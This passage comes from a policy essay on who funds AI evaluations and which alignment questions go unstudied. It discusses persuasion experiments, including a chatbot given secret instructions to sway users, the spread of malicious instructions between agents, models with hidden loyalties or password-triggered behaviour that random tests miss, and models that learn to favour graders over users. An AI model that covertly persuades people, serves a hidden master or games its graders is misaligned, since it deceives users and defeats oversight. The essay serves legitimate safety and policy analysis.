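A mixed system might keep some of that work. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways to develop a test: a government builds it, a government works with contractors, outside groups build it with grants, or an AI company builds it directly. The paper also offers nine criteria for deciding who is capable of developing a given evaluation and suitable for the job. In a system that combined these approaches, grants could support early work on an unfamiliar danger while contractors ran established tests for public bodies.

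Neither arrangement would work for unreleased models if developers could still turn testers away. The EU's code of practice partly solves this by requiring signatories to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. Kalkar and colleagues would go further and have an impartial arbitrator make binding decisions when a company and an evaluator disagree about access. They would also have lawmakers set the criteria for which systems need independent evaluation, so that evaluators don't decide which risks deserve regulation.

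## Alignment questions that no developer pays to have studied

Almost any question looks neglected when described narrowly enough, so a list of neglected questions needs a rule. A simple rule is to count a question as unfunded if no developer has published a request for work on it and no system card reports outside work on it. Free access counts as funding, since evaluators value it much as they value money. The request must concern the question itself, so OpenAI's general invitation to find risks it has missed doesn't count, because it would cover any question.

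The rule can't detect confidential contracts, so a question that meets it is one for which there is no public sign of demand. Donors or governments may still have paid for research on it, which makes the label narrower than "undone science". Six questions that developers might plausibly have neglected fare as follows, as of early December 2026:

| Question | Closest request from a developer | Unfunded by developers? |
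|---|---|---|
| Do AI models change their users' beliefs over months? | Tests of manipulation | Yes, narrowly |
| What happens when agents from different developers interact? | None | Yes |
| Does a model secretly serve its developer or an insider? | Tests for scheming | Yes |
| Are people gradually losing control of their institutions? | Studies of over-reliance and economic effects | Yes |
| What harms appear only in real deployments? | Reviews of models in internal and external use | No |
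| Do evaluations measure what they claim to? | Transluce's review of OpenAI's alignment tests | No |

### Two questions that developers already ask about

A test can produce a precise score without measuring what its name suggests. For instance, if a model can tell it is being tested (evaluation awareness), an honesty test may measure whether the model noticed the test rather than whether it is honest. To address this problem, Anthropic's 2024 call offered money for better methods, and in May 2026 OpenAI published advice on designing outside evaluations that assess models validly. Transluce's review of OpenAI's alignment tests addresses the same problem, and its staff can also read safety case documents for the review. OpenAI agreed to the review and is supporting it, so test validity does not belong on a list of questions that no developer pays to have studied.

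Harms that appear only in real deployments also don't belong on the list of questions that no developer pays to have studied. Constantin reports that OpenAI wants assessors to review safety cases for internal and external deployment, and Apollo Research will check whether models have attempted subversion while OpenAI was using them internally.

Developers also do some of this work themselves. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers the company's monitoring of models in internal use, its simulations of deployment, and whether test results hold outside the test. When the evidence is in a developer's own logs, which no outsider can match, in-house work is a fair reply to complaints of neglect. It is less reassuring when the developer would prefer to find nothing. OpenAI gives "protections against self-confirmation" as a reason for bringing in outsiders.

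Kalkar and colleagues complain more broadly that new laws and evaluation programmes concentrate so heavily on catastrophe that they put developers' agenda ahead of harms already common in deployment. One of their examples is a model that can both draft emails and screen job applicants. Only the screening might call for independent evaluation, and a test of the model alone can't show which use a customer intends.

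The organisations that use AI are the ones in a position to collect evidence of such harms, but they often don't, and they rarely get the developer's information about how the model works. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey in which 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function, so many employers could use this evidence. The researchers worry that investment will instead produce "a field highly capable of answering developers' questions" but of little help to anyone deciding whether to adopt a product. Kalkar and Chowdhury are affiliated with Humane Intelligence, an evaluation company that could gain customers if evaluation became broader.

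There is still a good argument for putting catastrophe first, because people can learn from everyday failures and correct them but may not get a second chance after a catastrophe. Kalkar and colleagues also accept that existing rules for particular industries are sometimes enough, and independent researchers already use public models to study some everyday harms, such as bias. But people can only correct harms that somebody notices, and a rejected job applicant usually can't tell whether a model was at fault.

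Research on catastrophe and research on everyday harms compete for money and lawmakers' attention, but much less for staff. Kalkar and colleagues want field tests in homes and workplaces, with disabled people among the testers, and a specialist in scheming has few of the skills needed to run them. Cutting research on catastrophe would do little to address everyday harms unless somebody also paid to hire people with different skills.

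### Persuasion after OpenAI stopped tracking it

OpenAI's treatment of persuasion is the clearest case of a developer withdrawing demand for evaluations. OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk in its 2023 safety framework but dropped it in the April 2025 revision. The revised *Preparedness Framework* counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A change in the opinions of millions of people is hard to express in those terms. OpenAI also stressed automated evaluations that could keep up with more frequent model updates, and studies that need human participants are hard to automate. The company said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, including its rules against political campaigning and its investigations of misuse.

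Some demand for this testing remains. Google DeepMind's framework covers harmful manipulation, as does the European Union's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's public safety summary under that code, so the law may restore some of the testing that OpenAI dropped.

The known outside contributions to recent OpenAI and Anthropic system cards don't include a persuasion study, but outsiders have kept studying persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. Five of the eight researchers work at UK AISI, and several are at Oxford.

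In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically lasting about 14 minutes, with a person or an AI model that tried to persuade them, and rated the position again. A comparison group chatted with a model about a neutral subject. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics and got paid time to research them. In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after spending eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place.

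| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement they produced (percentage points) | AI's lead over them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then limited the AI to replies about as short and slow as a debater's, and it lost its lead over the coached debaters. In the first experiment, debaters had averaged 54 words per reply and the AI 294, so much of the advantage seems to come from how much information a model can produce quickly. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

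*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from four developers in experiments with 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least.

Both studies measure what happens once a persuasive conversation has started. Influence over months also depends on how often people have such conversations when they use AI for their own purposes. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) came much closer to measuring that in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot service, which ran on DeepSeek and Claude models, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it.

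After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups for another eight weeks and paid them to have at least ten conversations a week. In one group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the conversation offered a natural opening and at most once per session. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them ended with a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

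Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. Velez and colleagues estimated that if a proposed payment of $1,500 a month had been on a ballot, the hidden persuasion would have shifted 1% of votes and the open conversation 21%. The 1% figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points).

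The hidden persuasion had so little effect largely because the chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added suggested topics and economic news to the service, and the share reached 60% by the end. If the whole effect came from the participants who saw a mention, it averaged 0.034 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.057 standard deviations, among them, still less than a sixth of the effect of one open conversation.

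In a side experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot and secretly instructed it to be positive about social media with some of them. Those participants' attitudes shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, and more than half of the effect remained three weeks later. So the chatbot could covertly persuade people when the relevant subject came up.

This is reassuring about secret political steering, but it doesn't settle the wider question. The experiment covered one issue that few Americans think about much, and eight weeks is short. The chatbot was also following an instruction to argue. A model without such an instruction could still affect people through habits that appear in most conversations, such as agreeing with the user, whether or not there is a chance to raise a particular issue.

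Coefficient Giving funded both American studies. Research on persuasion therefore continued after OpenAI stopped tracking it, which counts against the idea that research on a subject ends when a developer loses interest. Nobody can say how much more research there would have been if OpenAI had kept tracking it. In its first framework, OpenAI committed to testing for persuasion but not to buying tests from outsiders, so vendors may never have had much business to lose.

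The research that continued relied on participants and public models. Without a developer's help, outsiders can't test an unreleased model or see how often people raise politics with ChatGPT. Velez and colleagues had to create a chatbot service and pay people to use it to estimate what a developer could look up in its own records.

A model's influence on people's beliefs over months only narrowly meets the rule. Anthropic's 2024 call mentioned the related topics of manipulation, over-reliance and emotional attachment, but testing whether a model manipulates people is different from following their beliefs over time. The best alternative explanation for developers' neglect is that such a study is slow and expensive, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time it ends.

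### Agents from different developers

An AI agent may behave well in every test its developer runs and still contribute to harm when it deals with other companies' agents. Suppose that a malicious instruction spreads between agents that exchange messages. If each compromised agent contacts k others, and each of those obeys the instruction with probability p, then every compromised agent produces on average

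R = kp

new ones. A developer can measure p by testing its own agent. If p is 2% and agents usually contact ten others, R is 0.2 and the attack dies out. If they contact 100 others, R is 2, and each round of messages produces twice as many newly compromised agents as the one before, at least at first. The developer gets the same test result in both cases, because k depends on how customers connect the agents.

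Kalkar and colleagues cite research by Kroll and others, who argue that safety depends on interactions within a wider system of people and technology, so nobody can infer it from a model's performance alone.

None of the developers' published requests covers interactions between agents from different companies, and neither do the known outside contributions to system cards. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which specialises in the subject, and other charities have supported some research. The neglect is better explained by a lack of agreement on what to test than by a lack of access, since researchers can do much of this work with public models. Six developers with three models each already produce 135 pairs of models from different developers, before anyone chooses a task or considers larger groups.

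A developer also has little reason to be the first to pay for such a study. It would bear the whole cost while its competitors benefited equally, and it might be blamed for a failure that another company's agent started. METR's exercise with four developers shows that rivals will sometimes accept a common assessment, though that exercise concerned each company's use of its own agents. A government or an insurer might be a more natural customer, since either could end up paying for the damage no matter which agent caused it.

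### Models with hidden loyalties

Somebody could also build a model that secretly serves a person or company other than its user. The model might favour its developer's commercial or political interests, or obey an engineer who had tampered with its training. Velez and colleagues recall that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Those claims were easy to spot, but a subtler attempt might not be. Velez and colleagues chose basic income for their experiment partly because AI developers have an interest in it. A nonprofit chaired by OpenAI's Sam Altman has studied it as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

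Tests for scheming look for models that covertly pursue goals their developer did not intend. They might catch a model that a rogue engineer has corrupted, but they don't look for one that the company itself designed to favour the company, because that model is doing what its developer intended. Apollo Research will investigate whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control, and a model loyal to OpenAI would have no reason to do so.

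An engineer who tampered with a model would harm its developer, among others, so developers have good reason to pay someone to look for tampering. They have much less reason to pay someone to look for models' loyalty to the developers themselves. There are no published requests for either search.

The best other explanation is that hidden loyalties are extremely difficult to find. If a loyalty affects one in every 100,000 conversations, then 10,000 random test conversations have about a 90% chance of missing it, since (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 0.90. About 300,000 conversations would reduce that chance to 5%, but only if they resembled the ones in which the loyalty appears. Random testing would almost certainly miss a loyalty that a secret password activates.

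Training data, records of who changed it and frank conversations with staff would probably be more useful than further tests, but OpenAI's pilot suggests they would be hard to get and use. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo says it can't publish information from its discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. The restriction keeps rumours out of Apollo's reports. But if an employee revealed a hidden loyalty and Apollo couldn't establish it independently, readers might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

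The donor-funded basic income experiment provides some evidence about how much harm a disloyal model could do, because its chatbot actually had a hidden purpose and achieved little. That result may not apply to other kinds of work, since a disloyal model that wrote software or gave legal advice could do damage without changing anyone's mind.

### Gradual loss of control over institutions

Developers' safety frameworks treat loss of control mainly as something an AI system might cause by acting against its overseers. People could also lose control gradually, without any model misbehaving, if governments and companies hand over so many decisions to AI systems that nobody can explain or reverse them.

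Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency depended on an outside company, FAST Enterprises, to get data out of the agency's algorithmic system. When the state auditor asked for data, the agency failed to provide credible, complete and timely records, which hampered later audits. Testing how accurately the system handled claims would not have exposed this problem, because it came from the agency's dependence on its supplier.

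Anthropic's 2024 interest in over-reliance and economic change is the closest any developer has come to requesting work on this subject. Most of the research so far is theoretical and comes from academics and nonprofits. The best alternative explanation for the neglect is that the loss is hard to measure. Suppose officials overrule 10% of an AI system's recommendations in its first year and 2% in its fourth. The officials may have stopped checking, or the system may have improved. A researcher could find out which by planting known errors and counting how many the officials catch. But even if an AI developer wanted to pay for that study, the agency would have to authorise it, and a trend would take years to appear.

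The complaint that evaluation leaves the burden of proof with the public is strongest for questions like this one, which have no accepted test. The critic who made it thinks companies should have to prove that their research is safe before they continue, because experts disagree so widely about the risk of human extinction. If the danger is a gradual loss of institutional control, outsiders may not be able to prove it is happening until it is hard to reverse.

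Defenders of evaluators reply that companies can generally act unless a law stops them, and that lawmakers who want to change this need evidence and people who can check compliance. In 1938 the US Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe, and in 1962 that they were effective, each time after a public disaster. Evaluators could supply the expertise for a similar change in AI, and Illinois already plans to rely on outside auditors from 2028. Demanding proof where no accepted test exists would also amount to a ban, which the critic would welcome but many people who want stricter rules would not.

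Safety cases move some of the burden of proof to developers, but a developer doesn't have to prove anything about institutions unless a regulator or assessor insists on it. The critic's complaint is therefore strongest for questions that nobody has asked developers to address, and an evaluator who only checks a developer's claims can do little to answer it.

### How training incentives became a funded question

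Until recently, the question of what training rewards a model for was probably one that no developer paid to have studied. Outsiders could rarely study it because they seldom saw anything except finished models. Now it is on OpenAI's list for assessors, and Apollo's embedded assignment starts with it.

This question was easier to fund than the others, partly because evaluators already had methods for studying it. Apollo Research's joint work with OpenAI had also shown that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly prioritize a grader's preferences over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders. That is a commercial problem as well as a safety problem, because customers don't want an agent that ignores them. The Hugging Face attack then gave OpenAI a public reason to act.

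Developers seem most likely to start paying for searches for tampering by insiders. They would benefit directly, and one serious incident could create the demand. They seem least likely to pay for tests of whether a model is loyal to its developer, since an incident that made those tests urgent would also give the company a reason to keep outsiders away.

Funding doesn't guarantee a public answer. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. METR will get saved versions of the model, training records and monitoring data, but only for the one training run it is assessing. If the cause of a problem lies in an earlier run, METR will need OpenAI's permission to look there.
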